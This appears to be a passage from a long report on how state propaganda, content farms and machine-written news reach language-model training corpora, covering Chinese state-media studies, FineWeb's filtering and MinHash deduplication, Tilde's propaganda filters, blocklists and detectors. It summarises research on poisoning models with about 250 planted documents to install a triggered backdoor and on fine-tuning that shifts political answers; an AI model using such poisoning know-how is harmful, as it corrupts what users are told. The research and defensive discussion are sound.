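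The model's failure to recite RRN's articles is also hard to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that pages in Common Crawl don't necessarily reach a model. Meta may have filtered the articles out, but the model may also have trained on them too few times to memorise the wording, in which case it could still have picked up some of their claims.

The test establishes very little about the Pravda network, because the model's training text ends in December 2023. The network had not yet published most of its articles by then, and Common Crawl did not hold more than a few dozen pages from the main English site until almost a year later. Developers could have used the 40,000 pages for models released in 2026, but no published test seems to show whether such a model learned anything from them.

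### News scripted by the Chinese state

The best evidence that propaganda in training text can change a model's answers comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus built from Common Crawl data, for long passages that also appear in this material.

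They found a match in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share with a match ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Most of the text had spread to other parts of the Chinese web, where a list of state media domains would miss it. Li and colleagues used such a list on a different corpus and found that state media supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages. Matches from government and news sites also made up about 0.2% of Waight and colleagues' corpus, although the two studies define the material differently.

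Commercial models appear to have trained on this text too. Waight and colleagues gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. Depending on the model, they correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese corpus.

Waight and colleagues then ran the kind of comparison that is missing for the Pravda network. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights and relatively little Chinese training text, and trained it further on one kind of Chinese document at a time: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random pages from CulturaX. They gave each version 144 prompts about China and checked whether its answers favoured the government more than the original model's did. If the extra training had made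 no difference, the new version's answers would have been more favourable about half the time.

After 6,400 scripted articles, it happened almost 80% of the time when the prompts were in Chinese. The other documents also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so the scripts had an effect beyond that of adding Chinese text. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China autocratic. It called China democratic after 64,000 scripted articles, but still called it autocratic after 64,000 random pages.

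This experiment shows that the text caused the change, but not how much of it a normal corpus would have to contain to have the same effect. The model trained on the 6,400 articles alone, at the end of its pretraining. In an ordinary corpus, they would be scattered among billions of other documents.

The results from commercial models fit the same explanation without proving it. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions about China in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had nine people judge them. The judges found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the split was about even. Chinese web text may be more favourable to the government for reasons other than scripting, so the difference can't all be attributed to state-coordinated media.

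The language of a question can affect how well a model resists disinformation. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models with the same base, some of them adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. When they asked questions in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. Who adapted a model, or for whom, is therefore a poor guide to what it will repeat.

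Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. The Chinese state wrote its scripts for human readers, so they don't meet the definition of data poisoning. The scripts' reach also comes from political control over newspapers, which a network of unread websites doesn't have.

### How much planted text is enough?

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study that people often cite. It found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of different sizes, up to 13 billion weights. DFRLab mentions the result as a reason to worry about the Pravda network.

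Surprisingly, the number of documents needed stayed about the same as the models grew. Many people would have expected an attacker to need a fixed share of the corpus, and so far more documents for a larger model trained on more text. Almost anyone could meet a requirement of 250 documents. DFRLab describes the largest models in the study as "very large", but Llama 3.1 405B has about 31 times as many weights, so the result may not hold for the biggest models.

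More importantly, the study used planted documents to teach the model a narrow behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. This is a real security problem, but it is very different from getting a model to state as fact that the United States ran bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine.

The difference lies in what the rest of the corpus contains. Suppose a model learned only by counting, so that its confidence in a continuation matched the share of relevant documents that supported it:

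| What the planted documents are about | Planted documents | Other documents that disagree | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger that appears nowhere else | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure event | 250 | 10 | 96% |
| A widely reported event | 250 | 100,000 | 0.25% |

Only the planted documents show what should follow the trigger, whereas a false claim about a major event is mixed in with everything else people have written about that event. Planting 250 articles would therefore hardly change the third row, whatever the size of the rest of the corpus.

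Real models don't keep such a tally, and one might learn that Pravda sites make a certain claim without repeating it when a user asks a neutral question. Later training can also change how it answers. A changed belief would have to show up in answers to differently worded questions, in other languages and on related topics, while a triggered behaviour need not. For example, a model that had come to accept the laboratories story might include it unprompted in a history of biological weapons.

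The second row of the table describes a data void inside the training corpus. Such voids are probably more common in languages with little text on the web. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, compared with well under 1% in English. In both languages, outlets under government control accounted for more than half of those state-media pages, and so supplied about one in ten of all Uyghur pages and one in twenty of all Belarusian pages.

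## FineWeb: turning a web crawl into a training corpus

After a crawl collects a Pravda article or a content farm's story, the developer's software determines whether a model trains on it. Most developers keep that software private. The best-documented exception is FineWeb, a dataset that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released in 2024 along with the code for every step. The first release contained 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 Common Crawl archives. The dataset's page, Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, lists a later total of more than 18.5 trillion tokens, with crawls up to June 2025.

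Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's processing steps by experiment. To test a step, they trained small models (1.7 billion weights) that differed only in whether their training text had gone through that step. They then compared the models' average scores on eight tests of common sense and school knowledge. "Quality" in FineWeb therefore means whatever raises those scores, and none of the tests covers recent news.

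### From 36 trillion tokens to 15 trillion

The software first drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of adult and malicious sites or contain suspicious words. It then extracts the main text from the remaining raw pages. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but these include too much menu text. For the April 2019 crawl, they gave 254 billion tokens, while FineWeb's own extraction gave about 200 billion. The model trained on the larger set performed clearly worse.

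Next, a classifier scores how likely the text is to be English, and the software keeps pages that score at least 0.65. The remaining pages go through rules that DeepMind wrote for MassiveText, the corpus used to train its Gopher model. These rules remove pages with too much repetition, unusual word lengths or too many symbols. One rule requires a page to contain at least two common words such as "the" or "with", which a list of product codes would lack.

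| Steps | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Blocked addresses, text extraction, English only, MassiveText rules | 36 trillion |
| Near-duplicate removal within each crawl | 20 trillion |
| Rules from C4 and FineWeb's own rules | 15 trillion |
| Educational-quality classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

The counts follow the order in which the team developed the steps. The released software applies all the rules before it looks for near-duplicates.

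From C4, an older corpus, FineWeb took rules that delete lines about cookies or JavaScript and drop pages that are very short or contain a curly bracket, a sign of computer code. Penedo and colleagues rejected C4's most effective rule, which deletes every line that doesn't end in punctuation, because it removed about 30% of all tokens. They wrote a milder version instead. It was one of three new rules, chosen from 16 candidates, that drop a page if:

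- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation (this removed 10.1% of tokens);
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines (12.5%);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%).

Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point. One table in the paper gives the second limit as 1%, probably by mistake, since the main text gives 10%.

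A county newspaper might publish its election results as two sentences followed by 40 lines such as "Ward 3: 412 votes". Only 5% of the lines end in punctuation and 95% are short, so the page would fail two of the rules, although it may be the only public record of the count. A fluent 450-word report on a bridge closure would very likely pass whether or not the bridge exists, because the rules don't test for accuracy or authorship.

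The rules can also reject good journalism because of the page around it. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a similar pipeline for Portugal's national web archive and tested it on a collection made up mostly of news and government pages. When they deleted very short and repeated lines before applying the rules, 19% more documents passed, because leftover menus and buttons no longer counted against them.

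### Finding near-duplicates by hashing

A crawl of two billion pages contains about two quintillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. FineWeb uses a shortcut called MinHash, which gives each document a short signature and looks for documents whose signatures partly match.

1. The software lists every run of five consecutive words in a document. These runs are called 5-grams, and a 450-word article has 446 of them.
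2. A hash function turns each 5-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same five words. The software keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives the document a signature of 112 numbers.
4. It divides the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket.

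The method works because each distinct 5-gram in two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents' smallest hashes match only if that 5-gram appears in both. The chance that the documents match on one number is therefore their similarity s, the number of 5-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 5-grams in the two combined.

All 8 numbers in a bucket agree with probability s⁸. The chance that at least one of the 14 buckets agrees is

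chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

| Similarity s | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

The settings are meant to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. The software also links matches into chains, so if A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster. It keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster. If a news agency corrects a story but some websites keep the old version, both versions will usually be in the same cluster, and the software may keep the uncorrected one.

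Removing near-duplicates discards an especially large share of news archives. It cut FineWeb by 44%, from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. The same method cut the Portuguese archive by 80%, from 731 million documents to 148 million. Vinagre and colleagues attribute this to many years of repeated crawling, particularly of news sites that the archive visited daily.

Penedo and colleagues first tried to remove duplicates across all 96 crawls at once. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained on the data with duplicates left in. To find out why, they looked at a crawl from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. A model trained on the discarded text did better than one trained on the remaining text, which contained more adverts and lists of keywords. Text worth keeping online for years reappears in later crawls, so it was treated as a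 duplicate, while much of the junk appeared only once. They then removed duplicates within each crawl separately.

### Two pairs of stories

Automated news adds two kinds of near-repetition to a crawl. Template systems fill the same sentences with different facts, and language models can produce several differently worded stories from one set of facts.

For the first kind, take the invented Tarrow Pumps earnings story and another from the same template:

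> PEORIA, Illinois — Belmar Foods Inc. earned $8.1 million in the third quarter, up 12 percent from a year earlier. Its profit of 45 cents per share was well above the 40 cents analysts expected. Revenue of $96.3 million was in line with forecasts.

Without its headline, the Tarrow story also has 43 words, and 34 of them are the same. The nine changed words (the place, the name and five figures) are spread through the text, and each one alters up to five 5-grams. Each story has 39 5-grams, but only 12 appear in both. Together the stories have 66 distinct 5-grams, so their similarity is 12 / 66, or 18%.

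For the second kind, suppose a county announces the closure of a bridge and two websites have a language model rewrite the press release:

> Marsh County will close the Mill Road bridge on Monday for six weeks of repairs, and drivers will need to find another route. "The deck has reached the end of its life," said Dana Holt, the county engineer.

> The Mill Road bridge in Marsh County will close to traffic on Monday for six weeks of repairs. County engineer Dana Holt said "the deck has reached the end of its life".

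A reader would see at once that these come from the same source. They share only five 5-grams, all inside the quotation.

| Pair | Shared 5-grams | Distinct 5-grams | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings stories | 12 | 66 | 18% | About 1 in 60,000 |
| Earnings stories, every number replaced by 0 | 35 | 43 | 81% | 95% |
| Rewritten press release | 5 | 62 | 8% | About 1 in 40 million |

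If the software compares the words as written, FineWeb's settings would almost certainly miss both pairs. If it first replaces every number with a zero, the earnings stories in the second row differ only in place and company, and it will probably catch them. The paper describes no such replacement for MinHash, although the team tried one in a separate experiment on repeated lines.

The result is much the same for longer stories. At 150 words, the lower end of AP's range, two stories can differ in only about four separate words before their similarity falls below 75%, and an earnings report usually contains more than four figures.

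Adjusting the numbers would not help with the rewrites. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's long web report on how it built the dataset, notes that MinHash compares only the wording of texts and that matching by meaning requires other methods. Those methods could match the two bridge stories, but they might also treat two reporters' independent accounts of a council meeting as duplicates.

### Scoring pages for educational value

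FineWeb-Edu is a much smaller version of the corpus. The team had Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching up to grade-school level. They used the scores to train a small classifier, ran it on all 15 trillion tokens and kept pages that scored at least 3. This removed about 92% of the text.

Scores on school-type tests rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. But the resulting model was worse at predicting ordinary web pages. On Wikipedia articles about mass media, its perplexity was 18.1, compared with 14.4 for a model trained on FineWeb.

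The classifier gives higher scores to pages about education and history than to those about business, finance and entertainment, which puts earnings reports at a disadvantage. A report on a bridge closure would probably score 1 or 2. A model-written explainer on how bridges work could easily score 4, even if half of its figures were wrong. Under its instructions, Llama awards points for relevance, coherence and clear writing, but none of the five points is for accuracy.

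### A count of telltale phrases

While testing filters, the team noticed that some crawls produced better models than others. For each of the 96 crawls, they applied the basic rules, removed near-duplicates, and trained two models with 1.8 billion weights on 27 billion tokens of the remaining text. Models trained on the last few crawls did particularly well, and the team wondered whether text generated by language models might be part of the reason.

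Hugging Face had no reliable way to detect machine-written text, so the team counted seven expressions that ChatGPT often used: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their frequency should have stayed about the same if the amount of machine-written text had not changed. It did until the crawl of March and April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The models trained on those later crawls did not get worse. The dataset's page recommends the crawls from late 2023 to April 2024 for training on less than 550 billion tokens.

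The team concluded that machine-written text did not seem to "drastically harm" the models and might even have improved them. They added that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

That reading is reasonable, but the test is weak evidence that machine-written text is harmless. Crawls differ in many ways, including which sites they cover, and the team could not explain the differences between the older ones either. A crawl with better pages overall could produce better models than earlier crawls even if its machine-written pages did some damage. Separating the two effects would require comparing models trained on the same crawl with and without its machine-written pages.

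The test is also dated, because its newest crawl is from April 2024 and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that machine-written text has become more common on the web since then. The eight benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions with settled answers, so a model could lose variety in its writing, or learn a false account of a council vote, without scoring lower on any of them.

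### When no filter wins

Every FineWeb experiment used a fixed and fairly small amount of training, so a bad page took the place of a better one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studied the case where computing power is plentiful and text is scarce, and found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, did best on the unfiltered crawl.

They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

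| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds near-duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Then they trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as many times as was useful, and measured how well the models predicted text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus. A tiny model with 15 million weights did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on the versions from the four looser filters, and this seemed unlikely to change with more training. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. This is striking because two of the three test collections were themselves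 heavily filtered web text.

Filtering leaves less text, so a model starts repeating pages sooner and learns less with each repetition. DCLM-Baseline left only 14 million tokens. To check whether this extreme scarcity explained the result, the researchers allowed 100 million tokens for that filter, and the unfiltered sample still did better.

They also deliberately added two kinds of junk text. One was random strings of letters arranged like words, and the other was real web pages with the words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. Both made small models worse. In larger models, the random strings did less damage and the shuffled pages helped. At 330 million weights, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest gave better results than the clean sample after about 11 billion tokens of training. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a scrambled sentence about the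 capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". They also think that a large model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, and they prove that this happens in a very simple linear model.

Developers still have reason to filter, and the researchers accept that filtering matters when computing power is limited. They repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion weights. The larger the sample, the more training it took for unfiltered text to give better results than RefinedWeb. Extending the trend to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. That pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the trend may not hold.

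The experiment provides very little evidence about near-duplicates. A random sample of 670 million tokens is about 1/360,000 of the pool, so even a story with a thousand copies would usually not appear in it. Training on the full crawl would include every copy.

### False text that resembles good text

The pool contains only crawls from before 2023, when language models had written very little of the web. Mohri and colleagues expect the machine-written share to grow and write that it is unclear whether this will do harm. Their random strings are a poor stand-in for machine-written text, since a model can easily distinguish them from real prose but has no such clue that a competently written news article is false.

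The researchers accept that false text of this kind could do real damage. They would expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages contained that claim. They argue that such pages are rare, and checked this by searching the crawl for documents on exam questions in four subjects and having a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The check covers textbook facts that many people have written about, but not a small company's profits or a vote in a rural county, for which one automated article may be the only source.

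Their appendix gives a simple condition for when filtering helps. Like the example of the 250 planted documents, it treats a model's confidence in an answer as the share of relevant documents that support it. Let P be the share supporting the correct answer before filtering, and let r be the fraction of wrong documents that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct ones it keeps. After filtering, the correct share is

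P / (P + (1 − P) × r).

This is higher than P only if r is below 1, meaning the filter removes wrong documents at a higher rate than correct ones. There is no particular reason to expect rules about punctuation and line length to do that.

Suppose ten pages report whether the county will close the Mill Road bridge. Two newspaper reports, a resident's blog and the council's minutes are correct, so P is 0.4. The other six pages are model-written rewrites of one mistaken story. If the filter drops the minutes for their short lines and the blog for its layout, it keeps half the correct pages and all six rewrites. Then r is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the correct share falls from 40% to 0.4 / 1.6, or 25%. If the six pages had instead been exact copies of one another, near-duplicate removal would have left one of them, and with all four correct pages kept, the correct share would have risen to 80%.

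## How developers choose which news sites and pages to keep

FineWeb's rules would keep both a Pravda article and a county newspaper's council report if each had full sentences and ordinary punctuation. To keep only the council report, a developer has to judge the website, the subject or the author. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages, mostly on public web corpora. It has described in unusual detail how it filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) say they believe nobody had filtered training text this way before.

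### Blocking domains and topics

Tilde's team first looked at the 300 most common domains in each language. It then deleted every page from domains on public and custom blocklists. The lists covered the Pravda network, Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted.

The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda. To find it, the team used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One group might contain "sanctions", "NATO" and "Kyiv", and another "flour", "oven" and "butter". The team sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects.

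This filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The finished corpus has 77.5 billion Russian tokens, so the deleted documents contained about 4 billion tokens if they were of average length. Bergmanis and colleagues give no separate figure for the blocklists.

They filtered Russian text more heavily than text in other languages because, under Russian law, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine can be imprisoned for up to 15 years, and what the law calls LGBT propaganda is banned. Russian web pages on these subjects therefore tend to favour the state's view, even on ordinary sites that no blocklist would include. The team also cites NewsGuard's chatbot audit, but this is weak support for filtering a corpus because the audit mostly measured what chatbots look up rather than what they learn in training.

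Deleting a whole topic also deletes documents that disagree with the state. A Russian-language report by an exiled journalist probably uses much the same words as a state agency's report on the same battle. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 Russian documents about the war, 900 of which give the state's version. If the filter removes 95% of both kinds, 45 state versions and 5 others remain, and the state's share is still 90%. The filter can help only if the model then relies more on documents about the war in other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues accept that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forums.

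Nobody knows whether the filtering changed the model's answers. Tilde did not train a second model on the unfiltered text, because training one had already taken about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and it ran no tests for political bias. It warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. Tilde could run a smaller test by giving an existing model extra training on the deleted documents, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

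### What a blocklist misses

A developer can apply a blocklist with little effort before reading any pages, but it misses propaganda that spreads to sites not on the list. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) measured in *SWARM* how much propaganda a blocklist would catch.

They chose 20 narratives common in Russian state media and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Do sanctions against Russia primarily harm the economy and population of the EU?" In January 2024 they searched for these subjects in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo. Two people read each of 2,183 resulting documents in English translation and judged whether it supported the narrative, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 388 documents, or 18%, supported the narrative.

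The blocklist combined four public lists of propaganda domains. It flagged about 319 documents, of which 137 really supported a narrative. Two numbers describe that result. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 137 / 319, or 43%. Recall is the share of supporting documents that the method finds, here 137 / 388, or 35%. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.43 × 0.35 / 0.78 = 0.39.

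F1 is 1 for a perfect method and is low if either precision or recall is low. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a method that never flagged anything would still classify about 82% of the documents correctly.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 43% | 35% | 0.39 |
| SetFit, a classifier trained on the labelled documents | 61% | 44% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model | 65% | 76% | 0.70 |
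| GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model | 73% | 69% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 reached 0.73, the best result, when it read the documents in their original languages instead of in translation.

The blocklist missed 251 supporting documents, and 69% of these were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had backfired on Europe. In the corpus that Waight and colleagues searched, Chinese state-coordinated text had also spread far beyond official sites.

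The blocklist did much better in Russian, with an F1 of 0.64, than in German (0.07) or Hindi (0.04). This is mildly encouraging for Tilde, whose main worry was Russian text, although Tilde used different lists, which nobody has tested against labelled documents.

The *taz* commentary also shows why a developer might not want a perfect score. Tonneau and colleagues labelled documents as supporting a narrative even if they contained nothing false. A reasonable economist could believe that sanctions have hurt Europe more than Russia. A developer who deleted every page supporting that view would remove one side of a real debate along with the propaganda that uses it.

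People find these judgements hard too. The first two readers disagreed on 16% of the documents overall. They disagreed on 25% of those about whether the Russian economy could prosper despite sanctions, but on only 4% of those about the cruder claim that homosexual soldiers make the Ukrainian army weak. The smaller language models often mistook a document that discussed a narrative for one that supported it.

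Mistakes of this kind would matter more in a crawl than in the test. GPT-5.4's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 99 of the 1,795 documents that did not support a narrative, or 5.5%. If a developer ran it on 1,000 pages about the same subjects, and only 20 of them supported a narrative, it would correctly flag about 14 pages and wrongly flag about 54. If the developer then deleted every flagged page, about four out of five deletions would be mistakes. The model would wrongly flag a smaller share of pages on unrelated subjects, such as recipes, which are easy to tell apart from propaganda.

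### Screening for model-written text

Developers could also screen a corpus for text that language models wrote. A detector such as Pangram judges one page at a time. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole batches of text instead, so that errors on single pages partly cancel out. Their score combines three measurements:

- how varied the vocabulary is;
- how quickly word sequences become rare as one goes down a list from the most common, since model-written text tends to have fewer rare ones;
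- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is, since they tend to disagree less about model-written text.

A developer takes the same measurements on text from before language models were common and works out how far the new batch is from normal. If f holds the batch's three values, μ the normal values and Σ a table of how the values vary together in the older text, the score is

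s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

If the measurements were unrelated, the score would combine their distances from the mean. A batch that was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from the mean would score √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Σ corrects for overlap, so that two measurements of nearly the same thing don't count twice. The developer then deletes the highest-scoring parts of the corpus until the rest falls below a threshold.

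The method ranked small test collections well by how much artificial text they contained, but much simpler methods did too. Vocabulary alone had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true amount, compared with 0.93 for the combined score, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The researchers had written the artificial text by hand in repetitive sentences, which made it easy to detect from vocabulary. A fluent article from a content farm would be harder to recognise.

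False alarms depended heavily on how the researchers set the threshold. They aimed to flag 5% of clean text, but a simple method flagged 21% of legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. Choosing the threshold with a separate set of clean documents kept the rate between 4% and 7% in every category, including news. But the supposedly human news in this test came from templates, so the result is weak evidence about real reporting.

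In their most important test, the researchers checked whether removing the flagged text makes a better model. They put eight invented facts into a small collection of text, 70% of it artificial, trained a small model on it, and asked the model for the facts. They then repeated the training, each time deleting more of the highest-scoring text.

| Share of text deleted | Facts recalled (handwritten filler) | Facts recalled (model-written filler) |
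|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 60% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 75% | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The artificial text had done almost no damage, so the filter had little to repair. At 75%, the filter had removed all or nearly all of the artificial text and was deleting the documents that contained the facts. Six of those documents remained in one version and five in the other, exactly matching the numbers of facts the models recalled.

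Myakala and colleagues blame the design of the test. Every model trained for the same number of steps on a tiny collection, so each fact came up often enough for the model to memorise it. The experiment is therefore not evidence that screening is useless, but it does show how a filter can do harm when a developer overestimates the amount of machine-written text. That mistake is easy to make because published estimates for the web differ so much.

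Computing time is also a problem. On one processor core, the three scoring models needed at least 3,674 hours to score a billion tokens. At that rate, a corpus the size of FineWeb's first release would take 55 million hours. Running the models only on doubtful batches cut the time by 62%. Graphics processors would cut it much further, but the researchers had none to test.

The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues provides better evidence that deletion could help. If a developer deleted every article that Pangram labelled AI-generated, and the error rates from the fact-check held for the whole collection, the share of articles containing a false claim would fall from about 7% to 5%. The developer would also lose about 5,500 articles with no false claims, some of them the only report of a local event. That seems a reasonable trade for a general-purpose model, but it is a bad one for a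 model meant to answer questions about small towns.

### Stopping at 2022

A developer could avoid most detection errors by using no text from after 2022, since language models had written very little of the web before ChatGPT. Older crawls would still contain AP's automated earnings reports, machine translations and plenty of propaganda.

To judge when a page was written, the developer should use the date of the crawl, because a crawl from 2021 can't contain anything written later. Most pages carry no date, and the new owner of an old news site can publish an article today under a date from 2015.

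Another advantage of old crawls is that they hold many articles from news publishers that have since blocked AI crawlers. A developer who used only crawls up to 2022 might therefore get more good journalism per page than one who used only the latest crawls.

But the model's training data would contain nothing about later elections, wars or laws. If a county closed a bridge in 2021 and reopened it in 2024, the data would cover only the closure. The model could search the web for newer facts, but it would depend on whatever the search returned, including content farms and Pravda pages. It would also have less recent information to help it recognise a false story.

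Developers can compromise by keeping old crawls whole and adding newer text only from sources they have checked. This suits subjects that many trustworthy publishers cover. For a rural county with one newspaper, newer coverage again depends on whether the developer has heard of that newspaper.

Leading developers evidently want recent text. OpenAI collected crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013 until May 2026, and gathered some other data as late as August 6, less than a month before the model's release.

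### What developers disclose

Those dates come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish such a summary, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out its form. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the summary must include the top 10% of the domains the company crawled.

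OpenAI's summary confirms that the model trained on Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler, data from partners, and synthetic data from earlier models such as GPT-5.6. The text totaled more than 10 trillion tokens. Where the form asks for domains, OpenAI gives only broad types, such as patent and research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The summary doesn't list news as a type of content.

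OpenAI says it filtered the text for quality and safety and removed duplicates. It also excluded some sites that repeatedly infringe copyright, using a US government list as a guide. It discloses no blocklist for propaganda and no screening for model-written web pages, though it may well use both.

OpenAI's other documents add little. *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, divides the training data into public internet text, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits improvements in alignment partly to "the composition of our pre-training data". This suggests that the choice of text can change a model's behaviour, but OpenAI doesn't explain there which text it added or removed.

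Other companies also leave out the names of websites. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, checked the summaries when enforcement began in August 2026. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, no company had named the sites it crawled. Anthropic's summary had no information about scraped domains, although Reddit had sued the company over scraping in 2025. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which covers 80 summaries, also reports vague and incomplete answers.

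The form leaves out a good deal of information. In *EU AI Act*, Maynard collected the summaries into one dataset and compared 11 entries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and an open model with only three billion weights all fell into the same size class, because the top class has no upper limit.

The Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that a list of trusted and banned websites for Claude leaked. The list came from Surge AI, a contractor, and concerned fine-tuning, and Anthropic said it had known nothing about it. The list is therefore poor evidence of which news sites Anthropic keeps for pretraining.

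Developers of open models often explain more. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company chose text for a model with 688 billion weights. One classifier sorted web pages into 26 subjects, including news, and another scored each page for educational value. The company set a separate score threshold for each subject. Its method therefore compares a news report about a bridge mainly with other news, whereas FineWeb-Edu compares it with science lessons.

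In the first stage of training, SK Telecom used 40% of the available English web tokens (3.68 trillion of 9.1 trillion) and 82% of the Korean ones (1.12 trillion of 1.37 trillion). In the second stage, it sorted pages into 14 academic and professional fields and used about 2% of the English tokens and 4% of the Korean ones. It doesn't report how much news it kept in either stage. The web filters it lists cover quality, duplicates, subject and difficulty, and none is meant to identify model-written pages.

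### Who lets the crawlers in

A developer can only choose among pages that it has. Website owners have used robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site, to turn crawlers away since 1994. The county newspaper's might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

Each block names a crawler and the pages it should avoid. The slash alone means the whole site, so the owner is asking OpenAI's training crawler and Common Crawl's crawler to stay away. The asterisk covers every other crawler, which may read everything except the subscribers' pages. Owners can also make exceptions. The video site Vimeo, for example, generally blocks GPTBot but lets it read some marketing pages (Calvano, 2025, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*).

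Since compliance is voluntary, some sites also set their servers to refuse requests from certain crawlers.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared these rules on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sources by hand, and looked for rules about 63 AI crawlers.

| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
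|---|---|---|
| Working sites | 3,299 | 672 |
| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
| Of these, share fully blocking at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Share fully blocking Common Crawl, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
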